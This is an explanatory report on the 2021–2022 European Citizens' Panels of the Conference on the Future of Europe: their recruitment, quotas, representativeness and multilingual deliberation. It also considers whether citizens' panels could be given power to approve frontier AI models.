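# The European Citizens' Panels of the Conference on the Future of Europe, and whether such panels could approve frontier AI

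## What were the European Citizens' Panels, and what have they to do with AI?

The European Citizens' Panels were four groups of about 200 ordinary people each, picked by lottery from all 27 member states of the European Union (EU) to recommend changes to EU policy. The European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission convened them as part of a year-long exercise called the Conference on the Future of Europe. Each panel met for three weekends between September 2021 and early 2022. One dealt with the economy, social justice, education and digital policy, another with democracy, the rule of law and security, a third with climate and health, and the last with migration and the EU's place in the world. Together they adopted 178 recommendations. The Conference Plenary, a larger body of politicians, officials, organisations and citizens, worked these and other contributions into 49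 proposals (Maurice, 2022, *Conference on the future of Europe*). The panels had no power to decide anything, and nobody asked them whether to allow any particular AI system.

### How the EU makes law

The Commission is the EU's executive and drafts legislation. Voters elect the Parliament directly. The Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. For most laws, Parliament and Council have equal say and must agree on a text before it takes effect, as the European Commission explains in *Adopting EU law*. National leaders also meet in a separate, similarly named body, the European Council, which matters here mainly because changes to the EU's treaties pass through it.

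Those treaties are agreements between the member states, and they set the limits of what the institutions may do. In public health, for example, Maurice notes that the EU mostly has a supporting role, with fuller powers only in a few areas such as serious cross-border threats. Giving the EU powers in a new field requires changing the treaties, and every member state has to ratify the change. Within the existing limits, the institutions can pass a regulation, which binds in full across the EU, or a directive, which sets a goal and lets each country decide how to reach it (European Union, *Types of legislation*). The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation.

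### Sortition, and the difference between advising and deciding

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. A citizens' panel, or citizens' assembly, is a group chosen this way that learns about a question, discusses it and makes recommendations. The Conference on the Future of Europe, which organised the 2021–2022 panels, used a slightly narrower definition. Its question-and-answer document, *The European Citizens’ Panels*, describes a group that a public authority calls together for some days and whose members have to reach an answer they can all accept.

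Choosing members by lottery is attractive because it reaches people who would never stand for office, and because nobody can campaign for a seat or buy one. DemocracyNext, an advocate of such panels, also argues in *AI governance* that a mixed group chosen this way can find common ground that a large majority of its members support, if it has time and good conditions. There are enough cases to test such claims. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites close to 600 that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, documented over twenty years.

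Nearly all of these bodies advise an authority, which asks them a question and is free to ignore the answer. A panel that sets an agenda has somewhat more power, because it can oblige an authority to consider a matter, though not to decide it in a particular way. A panel with the power to decide settles the matter itself. Public discussion often confuses these roles, as it has with the Irish assemblies. They recommended constitutional changes on same-sex marriage and abortion, but voters made those changes in referendums.

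Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, divide the range more finely, with AI companies and regulators in mind. Their scale starts at zero, where an authority decides alone, and climbs through five levels:

1. The authority consults the public when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets the answer as it wishes.
2. The public process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand.
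3. The decision binds, and the authority has no veto.
4. A set event, such as the planned deployment of a new model, starts a binding process automatically.
5. Democratic bodies also control when and how such processes take place.

The 2021–2022 panels belong at level 1. The institutions decided when to hold them, set the broad themes and made the final decisions. Members spent their first session choosing which issues to work on within those themes, so they controlled their own agenda but not the institutions'. An approval power over AI, meaning a legal power to permit or forbid the training, internal use or release of a system, would be at level 3 or 4, well above anything the EU has tried. The panels are therefore direct evidence of whether organisers can assemble such a group and whether its members can deliberate, but only indirect evidence of how members would use a veto.

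Ovadya and colleagues are cautious about moving to higher levels. If a process leaves its participants badly informed, fails to represent the public, or gives way to pressure from interested parties, making its output binding commits the authority to a bad decision. Their example of how a company might handle the release of a new model is at level 2, with the veto still in place.

### How the Conference came about

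On 5 March 2019, ahead of the May elections to the European Parliament, newspapers across the EU carried an open letter from the French president, Emmanuel Macron (Pangalos, 2019, *Macron letter urges significant reforms ahead of May's Euro-elections*). Macron treated Brexit as a symptom of a wider crisis and called for a "Conference for Europe" by the end of the year to propose whatever changes the EU needed, "even to amending the treaties". The full text, which the French Embassy in Ireland published as *For European renewal*, gives citizens' panels a fairly modest place. The conference would engage with them and would also hear academics, employers, unions and religious leaders. The letter mentions artificial intelligence once, as a technology that Europe ought to fund.

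Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea that summer as a candidate for president of the Commission. She promised a conference that would begin in 2020 and last two years, and said she was open to treaty change. Long arguments between the institutions over how the Conference should work, and then the pandemic, delayed its start beyond 2020. Members of the Parliament drafted a plan under which the institutions would commit to carrying out the recommendations through laws or treaty changes. But the Council stated in June 2020 that the Conference fell outside the treaties' amendment procedure, so any treaty change would have to go through that procedure from the beginning. Democracy International's *Conference on the Future of Europe needs to do more* (2021), a response from a group that campaigns for citizen participation, refers to a "yearlong deadlock".

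A Joint Declaration ended it, which the Council approved on 5 March 2021, exactly two years after Macron's letter appeared. The Conference opened on 9 May.

### What the Conference consisted of, and what the institutions promised

The Council of the European Union's *Joint Declaration on the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2021) provides for four main parts. The European Citizens' Panels were one, and the Plenary, which would debate what came out of them, was another. The institutions also opened a digital platform in all the EU's official languages, where anyone could post an idea, and member states could hold national citizens' panels and other events.

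According to Maurice, the platform drew five million visitors and the events drew more than 650,000 participants. Only 52,346 people, about one visitor in a hundred, took an active part on the platform, and people who post on an EU website or come to an EU event have selected themselves. The lottery was meant to avoid this self-selection. Six countries held national panels: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands. The Declaration's drafters meant the panels to take account of ideas from the rest of the Conference, but this mostly did not happen. Observers for the *Study on the Citizens' Panels* (Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues, 2022), the evaluation commissioned for the Conference, noted that nearly all discussion in the groups grew out of the members' own ideas and that facilitators rarely brought up the platform.

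The Plenary brought together representatives of the three institutions, national parliaments, regional and social bodies, civil society and citizens. The citizens included 80 "ambassadors" from the European panels, 20 from each. An Executive Board with three members from each institution, and no citizens, steered the Conference by consensus and drew up the Plenary's conclusions. Democracy International objected at the time that this sidelined citizens and risked making the Conference look like a top-down publicity scheme.

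The institutions' promises varied in strength. Von der Leyen made the strongest when the Declaration was signed: "we will listen. And then, we will act" (quoted in BGNES's *Engaging with citizens to build a more resilient Europe*). In the opening of the Declaration, the three presidents commit themselves to "follow up on the recommendations", with due respect for the limits of their powers. The passage on the final report is weaker, committing the institutions only to "examine swiftly how to follow up effectively", each within its own competences and in line with the treaties. An institution could keep that last promise without adopting any of the recommendations. These differences probably contributed to some of the later disappointment. Jones and colleagues found that panel members did not always realise they were only one element of the Plenary, and advised organisers of future panels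 to tell citizens more clearly who has the power to decide.

### The question about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At present, the companies that build these models largely judge for themselves how much danger is tolerable. They do this with capability thresholds. A company names something a model might be able to do, such as giving real help to a person making a biological weapon, and treats any model that can do it as too risky without further safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, reports that companies apply these thresholds in different ways and often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for. It also says that the methods for judging whether a model's overall risk is acceptable are underdeveloped.

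Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a more direct approach, which is to state how much risk would be too much. For example, a rule might set the maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. Specialists can try to estimate how much a model raises that likelihood, but they can't determine the right limit by testing or measurement, because it depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related political complaint that AI technologists are setting society's tolerance for risk, which should be decided through democratic deliberation.

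Several writers would give people chosen by lot a part in governing AI, and some cite the Conference as proof that this can work. Landemore and colleagues call it "a good precedent" for a global assembly on AI (they credit it to the Commission alone, though Parliament and Council were equal partners). Their assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and on a universal bill of rights, which local assemblies would turn into policy. Antoine Vergne, co-director of the public participation organisation Missions Publiques, comes closer to having citizens approve actual systems. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel citizens' juries to oversee artificial general intelligence, including one for "Safety Review", and says the European panels have repeatedly shown that citizens can deliberate across the continent. Vergne does not specify whether the safety jury could stop a release.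 The panels may have shown that citizens can deliberate, but they held no power, so they are weak evidence that a jury could do this.

The post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* supports using citizens' assemblies for only some parts of AI governance. It would have them state what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It considers them unsuited to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set in advance. Approving a particular model does not fit neatly into this division, because it requires experts to find out what the model can do and also a judgement, which is not expert work, about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

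A dangerous model could harm people far beyond the country that licensed it, so a national panel would represent only a small share of those at risk. A global panel would fit the risk better, but it would have no government behind it. Landemore, writing alone in August 2026 in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, accepts that a global constitution for AI would carry weight through reputation, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, and that no court could enforce it. The EU looks like a middle level. It covers 27 countries and roughly 450 million people, it has courts, and its regulations apply in every member state. It has also run a panel across all of those countries, which no other regional bloc has done. It is much less clear whether this is enough, partly because most frontier developers are based elsewhere. Landemore quotes an estimate that Europe has 5%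 of the world's computing power for AI and a single frontier laboratory.

A European panel with approval power would have to pass four tests:

- Fair selection: did citizens have a reasonable chance of a place, and does the group resemble the people it speaks for?
- Sound deliberation: did members get accurate and balanced information, enough time, and the freedom to reach their own conclusions?
- Effect on decisions: did those in power do anything differently because of the panel?
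- Authority over those affected: does the panel, or the body that acts on its word, have the legal right to bind the developers concerned, and do people who took no part have good reason to accept the result?

Jones and colleagues judged the 2021–2022 panels on representativeness, inclusiveness, quality of debate and impact. These criteria largely overlap with the first three tests, though the study measured impact only within the Conference. It had no criterion for authority, which an advisory panel doesn't need but a panel that could forbid a company to release a model would.

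## How were the 800 people chosen, and whom did they represent?

Most of the 800 were recruited by phone. The Commission hired Kantar, a market research company, whose national agencies did the recruiting in the summer of 2021. In 19 of the 27 countries, interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers. Jones and colleagues list the eight exceptions. Recruiters in Finland used the national register, and those in Croatia used a phone register. The agencies in Luxembourg and Estonia used databases of people they had recruited at random earlier. Recruiters in Ireland and Slovenia approached people in person, while those in the Netherlands and Romania started by phone and then approached people in person.

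Anyone who was interested answered a screening questionnaire, and the interviewer compared the answers with six quotas:

- Country: each had a fixed number of seats, with more per inhabitant for small countries than for large ones.
- Age: one third of members had to be between 16 and 25.
- Gender: equal numbers of men and women in each age group.
- Employment: 40% in work and 60% students, pensioners, unemployed people and others.
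- Place of residence: 72% from cities and larger towns, 28% from small towns and villages.
- Education: 40% with a degree, 60% without.

The recruiter accepted a person if there was still room for someone with their profile, and otherwise moved on to the next number. Kantar also recruited 200 reserves with the same overall profile as the 800. The Council of the European Union's *Practical modalities of the European Citizens' Panels* (2021) limited participation to EU citizens, which excluded residents of other nationalities.

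### Filling quotas by phone, or drawing from a pool

Jones and colleagues call this a one-step process. Most citizens' assemblies use two steps. The organisers first invite a large random sample of the population, often by letter, and register everyone who says yes. They then draw the panel by lot from these volunteers, subject to quotas. The organisers of the UK's 2020 national climate assembly, for example, sent 30,000 letters, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020).

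Organisers who select from a pool of volunteers can calculate each person's chance of selection and try to even the chances out. Kantar's method did not allow this, because a person's chance depended on when Kantar called. A graduate from Lisbon called in the first week might get a seat, while an identical graduate called a month later would find the quota full.

Filling seats one call at a time also makes it harder to meet several quotas at once. *Online Selection of Diverse Committees* (Do, Atif and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in this kind of recruitment between the number of people contacted and how representative the result is. The simplest of its three methods accepts each volunteer as long as the proportions still allow it, which is close to what Kantar did. The last few seats can then be hard to fill because they may require unusual combinations of traits. Kantar needed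 people with only primary schooling while also reserving a third of the seats for people aged 25 or under, and few young Europeans leave school that early. Software that selects from a pool of volunteers can search the whole pool for a combination that satisfies every quota.

Even then, perfectly equal chances are usually impossible. Volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population, as Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, explain, so members of an over-represented group must accept worse odds. The algorithms differ in which inequalities they tolerate. Raising the lowest chance as far as possible can leave a few volunteers certain of a seat, which rewards lying about one's traits. Holding down the highest chance can leave others with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose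 minimising the sum of two ratios:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 places, so the average chance is 10%. If individual chances range from 5% to 20%, the score is 2 + 2 = 4. Perfect equality would score 2. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead aims to find the most random lottery that the quotas permit. Organisers can also make the lottery checkable by publishing a list of valid panels, typically 1,000, and drawing one live. A volunteer who appears on 50 of the 1,000 panels knows that their chance was 5%.

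Algorithms for selecting assembly members are widely used. Flanigan and Volić report that organisers used one free website, Panelot, to draw the members of 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025. But an algorithm can only select from people who have volunteered.

### Who said yes

Few people accepted Kantar's invitation in 2021. The acceptance rate ranged from 0.7% to 30% across countries. It was 5% or lower in 14 countries, including six where it was 1% or lower. Malta and Ireland had much higher rates than the rest.

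*Una casa para todos* (Greubel and Stratulat, 2021), a report by two observers at the first panel, gives some idea of why. Many members had never heard of the Conference. Quite a few at first took the call for a sales pitch or a joke, and several accepted only after checking online that the Conference was real. Jones and colleagues mention a Canadian assembly that recruited its pool by letter and had acceptance rates of 10% to 38%, depending on age and gender. They suggest that printed invitations would look more credible.

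Attendance fell short of the 800 planned. The four panels together had 704 members at the first session, 702 at the second and 675 at the third, so the shortfall grew from 12% to 16%. These totals include replacements for dropouts, so probably fewer than 675 people attended all three sessions. Dropouts can also make a panel less representative, because some groups leave more often than others. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) documents this across 25 assemblies and proposes choosing reserves with the likely dropouts in mind, whereas Kantar's reserves mirrored the makeup of the panels.

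The largest gaps were in Poland and the Czech Republic, which Kantar blamed on low trust. Poland had 15 seats on each panel, but Poles filled only a third of them at the third panel's first session. Even after extra recruitment, fewer than 10 Poles attended the last session of each of the four panels, or fewer than 40 people from a country of about 38 million. Czechs filled between a third and a half of their seats at the first sessions of three panels.

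People with little schooling were also scarce. About 28% of the EU's population has a degree, but the organisers set a quota of 40%. Daniel Freund's *The Citizens' Assembly for Europe starts on 17.9* (2021), a guide by a Green member of the European Parliament, puts the share at 44% among those Kantar had selected by early September. About half of those who took part had a degree, and on the fourth panel 57% did. Freund's claim that the members matched the EU population on education, occupation, age and gender is therefore too strong. The organisers did not aim for a match on employment, since their quota was 40% in work and the EU's employment rate was 67%. The gender split was close to even.

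There is no way to tell whether the 800 people were representative in other respects. The recruiters set no quotas for ethnic origin, religion, income or disability, and Jones and colleagues agreed with the Commission not to collect data on most of these.

EuroPolis, an EU-wide deliberative exercise in 2009, skewed towards the educated, as the Conference did. Its 348 participants had finished their education at an average age of 21, compared with 19 for the 2,716 non-participants studied. EuroPolis' *Representativeness Analysis* also shows that men were more likely to attend.

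The Commission has since changed the method, but not to invitations by post. Posting invitations across the EU is difficult because Germany and Italy have no central population register. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) describes how German organisers have to ask each municipality separately for access to its register. For one national assembly, the organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters while dealing with no more than 80 municipalities.

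Recruiters now knock on doors instead of phoning. For the 2026 panel on democratic resilience, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs such lotteries, sent them to randomly selected locations in all 27 EU countries. Interested residents then entered a draw for 150 seats, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*. This two-step lottery also reaches people who would hang up on an unknown caller. Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026) gives the dates of the door-knocking as 22 May to 7 June.

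### What the quotas did to each person's chance

Germany had 27 seats on each of the four panels and Malta had two. That made 108 seats for about 83 million Germans, or 1.3 per million, and eight seats for just over half a million Maltese, or about 16 per million. A Maltese citizen was therefore about twelve times as likely as a German to get a place. France, Italy and Spain also had fewer than 1.5 seats per million people.

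The age quota had a smaller but still considerable effect. Jones and colleagues calculate that someone aged 16 to 25 was 3.7 times as likely to be on a panel as someone aged 26 to 54, and 3.2 times as likely as someone older. If the two effects multiply, a Maltese person aged 16 to 25 was over 40 times as likely to be on a panel as a German aged 26 to 54.

The country quota copied the principle behind seats in the European Parliament. Agence Europe's *Creation of Conference on Future of Europe is progressing slowly* also reports an agreement to have at least one man and one woman from every member state. Without a rule of this kind, Germany, France and Italy would have had about half of the seats, and Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta less than one each per panel. Young people got extra seats because the Conference was meant to focus particularly on youth. The organisers of a later Belgian panel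 made a more general argument, that people a little over 16 should have more places to make up for younger children, who can't take part.

However, a lottery appeals largely because everyone has the same chance of being chosen, and here they did not. Two people also cannot represent the range of opinion in Malta, so the country quota secures little more than a national presence. Jones and colleagues think it was reasonable to put nationality, gender and age first, but note that this left relatively little attention for other characteristics, such as attitudes to European integration. They suggest that future organisers consider quotas for broad regions instead of countries. That would free some seats, but a panel with no members from several countries would be hard to defend in those countries.

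The Commission's later panels have kept the youth quota. The European Commission's *People-powered Politics* states that recruitment from each country is proportional to its population. This cannot be strictly true of a 150-member panel if every country has at least one member, because Malta's exact share would be about a sixth of a seat.

All these chances are averages across people who would have accepted an invitation and people who would have refused. Those willing to take part had better odds because others refused. In a country with Germany's quota and a 1% acceptance rate, a willing person's chance would be around 130 in a million. In Malta, with an acceptance rate of 20% or 30%, it would be between 50 and 80 in a million. Who refused probably shaped the panels more than the unequal quotas did.

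### The gap in attitudes

People who refuse an invitation from the EU may well think differently about the EU from those who accept. Kantar's recruiters did not ask people about their views of the EU, but Jones and colleagues did so in a survey of panel members and compared the answers with Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll.

| | Panel members surveyed | EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image of the EU | 67% | 45% |
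| Negative image of the EU | 10% | 16% |
| Fully agree that more should be decided at EU level | 44% | about 20% |
| Disagree that more should be decided at EU level | 12% | 34% |
| Distrust EU institutions | 15–18% | 35% |
| Voted in the 2019 European election | 77% | about 50% |

Only 61% of members answered, and they may have been keener on the EU than those who did not. This alone is unlikely to explain the gap between members and the public. Even if everyone who did not answer had shared the general population's views, about 58% of members would have had a positive image of the EU, still 13 points more than the public.

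A more serious problem is that members filled in this "pre-event" survey after their first session, a weekend at the European Parliament in Strasbourg. By the end of the process, 75% of members said their image of the EU had improved, and some of that improvement may have come in the first weekend. So the figures cannot show how large the gap was when people accepted the invitation. The voting figure is better evidence, because a weekend in Strasbourg could not change whether members had voted two years earlier. But people tend to overstate how often they vote, and some of the youngest members had been too young to vote then.

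Jones and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the panels' youth and education. This is plausible for trust in the EU, which is 20 points higher among people who studied past the age of 20 than among those who left school at 15. Youth and education explain much less of the gap on EU powers. In the Eurobarometer figures that Jones and colleagues cite, 60% of people under 25 and 55% of people over 55 wanted more decisions made at EU level, and the difference by education was also five points. Filling a panel with young graduates would shift opinion by a few points, but the share who disagreed was 22 points lower on the panels than in the population. Most of the rest is probably due to self-selection, with some effect from the first weekend.

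### Selecting on attitudes

Organisers could correct for this by asking people their views before choosing them and setting quotas on the answers. In a panel of 200 that matched the population, 68 members would disagree that more should be decided at EU level. Judging by the survey, the actual number was about 24. Recommendations needed 70% of the vote, so if everyone voted, a group of 68 could block one but a group of 24 could not.

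Jones and colleagues recommend quotas of this kind, and there are precedents. The organisers of Scotland's 2019–20 assembly took account of people's views on Scottish independence and EU membership. A recent British panel on energy demand had quotas for concern about climate change and for political views. Its organisers argue in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) that assemblies have often been politically unbalanced because they did not select for political views. There is no settled way to decide which characteristics deserve a quota, according to *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), which reports two survey experiments on how people judge whether a potential member represents them.

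People can lie about their opinions. Recruiters can check a person's age on an identity card, but they can't check whether someone really distrusts the EU. Baharav and Flanigan show that their method limits what a person can gain by lying, and that the limit tightens as the pool grows, so a two-step lottery with many volunteers offers some protection. Quotas on opinion also require recruiters to record political views, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive.

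An attitude quota may also fill the seats with unrepresentative sceptics. People who distrust the EU and still give up three weekends to advise it are probably milder, or at least more hopeful, than those who hang up on recruiters. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* offers a partial correction. Its method uses volunteers' traits to estimate how likely each of them was to come forward, and gives the unlikely ones a better chance of selection. However, it corrects only for traits that organisers have measured in both the volunteer pool and the wider population. Attitude quotas would still have been an improvement in 2021, when the organisers had no check on opinion.

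### The same problem on a panel about AI

A Belgian panel on AI, which met over three weekends in early 2024, gives some idea of who would accept an invitation. Its organisers sent 16,200 letters, half of them to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. In response, 1,170 people (7.2%) signed up, and the organisers drew 60 members from them. All 60 turned up at the start and only three dropped out, a much better record than in 2021. Missions Publiques attributes this to the organisers' care for members, which included a €320 fee, childcare and a personal phone call to everyone selected.

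The quotas covered language, region, age, sex, social and economic situation, origin and eligibility to vote, but not views on AI. At the start, members rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 and agreed almost unanimously that it had many useful applications (4.9), but their trust in it averaged only 2.6 and their worry about its development 3.5. Missions Publiques gives no matching figures for the Belgian public, so we can't tell how unusual the members were. They were probably more interested in AI than most Belgians, since people who don't care about AI have little reason to spend three weekends on it.

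An EU panel on frontier AI would probably have both this skew and the 2021 one, attracting people with strong views about AI, in either direction, and people who trust European institutions. Those who trust the institutions might want strict EU control of AI companies, or might more readily believe official assurances that a system is safe, so it is hard to say which way the panel would lean on approval. Surveys have found that men and young people in cities are more likely to expect AI to do good, so the youth quota, which reserves a third of the seats for people under 26, could make a panel more favourable to approval than the public is.

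There are few precedents for choosing which characteristics to balance. The People's Panel on AI, a British group of 12, had a quota for experience with AI, ranging from people who could confidently explain it to complete newcomers (Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023)). That quota is worth copying, but it would not ensure a balance of opinion, since people who understand AI may be for or against releasing a given model. An approval panel should probably also balance hope or worry about AI and trust in the EU, and then how much risk people would accept in return for benefits. To set these quotas, organisers would first need to survey people in all 27 countries using the same questions.

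An approval panel would also need stricter exclusions. The Belgian organisers barred politicians, party employees, serving diplomats and people from the organising bodies. Where a decision could be worth billions to a company, the panel's organisers would also have to bar the staff and investors of that company and its rivals. Random invitations help because a company cannot arrange for its supporters to receive one.

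A panel's balance at the start does not determine what its members will think at the end. During the Belgian panel, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 and worry fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Members may have changed their views because they learned more about the subject, but the organisers had also opened the first weekend with demonstrations of 15 AI applications. If they had opened with 15 accidents involving AI, views might have moved the other way.

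## How did people from 27 countries deliberate together?

Over three weekends, the members of each panel chose topics, then worked out problems and possible policy directions, and finally wrote recommendations. Panel 1, which dealt with the economy and digital policy among other things, is the easiest to follow because Greubel and Stratulat described its first weekend almost hour by hour. It met in Strasbourg on 17–19 September 2021, online on 5–7 November, and in Dublin on 25–27 February 2022. The organisers had planned the Dublin session for early December, but Covid restrictions delayed it, so Panel 1 finished last even though it had started first. The other panels held their final sessions in Florence in December, Natolin (in Warsaw) in January and Maastricht in mid-February.

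### Strasbourg: choosing the topics

On the Friday, about 180 people met in the European Parliament. Guy Verhofstadt, a member of the Parliament who co-chaired the Conference's Executive Board, told them that citizens were "at the centre of the entire exercise". The participants then split into 15 subgroups of about a dozen people. The organisers had allocated members at random, while balancing men and women, including young people in every subgroup and allowing no more than five languages in each. A professional facilitator led each discussion. The opening questions were very broad: what matters most in your life, and what does the EU mean to you?

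On Saturday morning members imagined the EU in 2050, drew pictures of it and discussed the obstacles to achieving it. After lunch seven experts addressed the whole panel, two on the economy and jobs, three on education, youth, culture and sport, and two on digital policy. The organisers then randomly assigned each subgroup one of these three themes, so a member who wanted to discuss jobs might spend the afternoon on data protection. Each subgroup listed its ideas and ranked its top five.

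That produced up to 75 priorities. Overnight, staff sorted them into five "streams": work, the economy, social justice, education and digital policy. The streams contained 22 narrower subjects, including taxes, agriculture and cyber security. On Sunday morning the subgroups had about an hour to react to a printed list. German and Lithuanian speakers, among others, found the overnight machine translation hard to understand. Members asked for a few small changes, mostly to the wording, and the panel accepted the streams.

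Greubel and Stratulat thought this timetable gave too much time to general discussion and then rushed the choice of priorities. Three of the five subgroup meetings were about the EU or the panel's theme as a whole. The two observers heard members make separate points on many subjects but seldom argue opposing views on any one of them. When members ranked their priorities, they were mostly ranking ideas somebody had just thought of.

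### Online and in Dublin: from problems to recommendations

For the second session the organisers formed new subgroups, three for each stream, which stayed together until the end. Experts now spoke to each stream separately and took questions. Fact-checkers answered queries from the subgroups and passed the harder ones to experts. Each subgroup listed "issues" (problems to solve) and "orientations" (directions for a solution).

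The format was tiring. *What worked, what now, what next?* (High-Level Advisory Group of the Conference Observatory, 2022) describes two-hour blocks of expert talks, then an hour's break before members had to start work in their subgroups. Three foundations and a think tank set up the Observatory to follow the Conference. Greubel and Stratulat helped draft the report, so its criticisms are not fully independent of theirs.

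The Dublin session came nearly 16 weeks later. Members who could not travel joined by video. The Institute of International and European Affairs, which hosted the session, published an eyewitness account. In it, a subgroup's fourth meeting starts with the Bulgarians unable to hear the interpretation and a Finn asking for the Wi-Fi code.

Members first read the orientations from across the panel and marked the ones they thought most important. Each subgroup turned its share of these into one to five recommendations, collected comments from other subgroups and revised its text. Under the organisers' guidance, each recommendation had to state the change members wanted, their reasons and the orientations behind it. If members had discussed drawbacks, they were also supposed to describe them and explain why they had gone ahead anyway. On the Sunday the whole panel voted, and a recommendation needed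 70% support to pass.

Experts gave no talks at this session. Members sent questions through their facilitator to a "Knowledge and Information Corner", where staff collected answers. The Common Secretariat, staffed from the three EU institutions, checked each answer for accuracy, accessibility and neutrality before it went back to members.

### How interpretation changed the talk

The EU's 24 official languages make 552 possible combinations, counting each direction separately. Nobody can staff them all, so interpreters work in relay. *Multilingualism, a condition for keeping democracy alive*, Missions Publiques' interview with Colin Scicluna, a senior official in the Commission's interpretation service, gives the example of a Maltese speaker and a Finnish listener. One interpreter turns the Maltese into English or French, and a second turns that into Finnish.

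The interpretation system only works if speakers are disciplined. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025), by a researcher who observed all three sessions of Panel 2, describes the rules. Members had to sit at a microphone, speak at a moderate pace and keep to the language the organisers had assigned them. When some German speakers switched to English, moderators asked them to switch back. Technical problems could delay the start of a discussion by half an hour. A 77-year-old Hungarian man was largely isolated when his interpretation failed.

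Interpretation also made the conversation slower and stiffer. The evaluators, Jones and colleagues, noticed that people tended to make statements and were slower to reply directly to one another. When several members in a row shared a language, they often forgot to pause for the interpreters until somebody reminded them. This suggests that interpretation, rather than shyness or the subject, held back the exchange at other times. Listeners also missed much of the speaker's tone, because they heard anger or irony through an interpreter's even voice.

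The slow pace of interpreted discussion may have reduced the advantage of confident speakers, because it is hard to interrupt or talk over somebody when everyone is waiting for the interpreter. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* makes this argument and cites earlier research on the European Social Forum, a series of activists' meetings where most participants found multilingual meetings more inclusive than national ones. The idea is plausible, but the researcher watched only five subgroups and did not measure how long each person spoke. Jones and colleagues did measure speaking time, and found that each language's share roughly matched its number of speakers. However, they had no single-language panel for comparison, so their figures do not establish whether interpretation made the discussion more equal.

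There were no interpreters during the breaks. People mostly gathered with others who spoke their language, and only people who spoke several languages moved easily between groups. Members with good English could use the breaks to test an argument or win support, while others had to wait for the next formal session. Scicluna recalls that Secretariat staff sometimes interpreted informally.

### Agreeing on a text

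Writing together was harder than talking. The facilitator typed notes and draft recommendations into a spreadsheet on a screen, and Google Translate immediately put them into the subgroup's other languages. Once, a French speaker said "égalité" (equality). An interpreter translated this for the facilitator, who typed it in Romanian, and Google Translate turned it into "émancipation" in the French column.

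Jones and colleagues report similar trouble in other subgroups. In one, a member objected that "curriculum" had become "qualification". Such disputes took time away from discussing the policy. In another subgroup, a member called the Finnish version of a finished recommendation "horrible", and the facilitator asked people to go by the English. A facilitator on Panel 2 told members that "if it's good in English, then it should be satisfactory". Members who could not read English had to trust that the text they were approving meant what the others thought it meant.

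The way facilitators checked for agreement made this worse. They typically asked whether everyone was happy with a draft and looked for nods or raised hands. If nobody responded after several prompts, they took silence as consent, often under time pressure and after the more vocal members had agreed. A subgroup's consensus is therefore weak evidence of what each member thought. The panel's vote is better evidence because members had to support, oppose or abstain individually.

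### What newer machine translation changes

Machine translation has since made drafting faster. DemocracyNext's *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* (2026) describes a Commission panel on fairness between generations, which met in late 2025. Its 12 subgroups typically worked on an English text, which remained the reference version. Software instantly translated this text into four other widely spoken languages, while interpreters translated aloud for speakers of the rest. The software translated less well when it had to handle languages with fewer speakers. A German could therefore follow each change on the screen, while an Estonian relied mainly on listening.

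The Commission still uses human interpreters for speech. Scicluna says AI can help when delegates read out prepared speeches, but works poorly when people jump between subjects or express themselves unclearly, as panel members often do. Interpreters have an obvious interest in this argument, and Scicluna supports it with experience rather than test results. His stronger argument is that AI's mistakes become more convincing as it improves. The Finnish member could see that the translation was bad, but people may vote for a fluent mistranslation without noticing the error. Better software therefore strengthens the case for Jones and colleagues' 2022 recommendation that human translators and the facilitators clarify what members meant.

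A local assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, took a different approach. According to DemocracyNext's *Deliberation in Europe’s Most Multilingual Country* (2026), a phone on each table transcribed the discussion, and an AI system translated the transcripts. Facilitators and members were meant to interpret for one another during the conversation itself. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* reports that this often slowed the discussion and that some members were hesitant to speak. Translating a record of a discussion seems to be much easier than keeping the discussion quick and natural.

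### Who spoke, and who stayed silent

The best evidence on participation in 2021–2022 comes from Jones and colleagues, who worked under contract to the Commission. Their observers each followed one subgroup for a whole weekend and noted when each person spoke. They covered 16 of the 60 subgroups in the first session and 12 in each later session. The speaking times are approximate, because observers recorded them by hand while following the discussion, and people sometimes talked at the same time. Jones and colleagues also surveyed members after every session and held 68 interviews: 37 with ordinary members, 17 with ambassadors, 12 with facilitators and moderators, and two with contractors. They deliberately included both satisfied and dissatisfied members.

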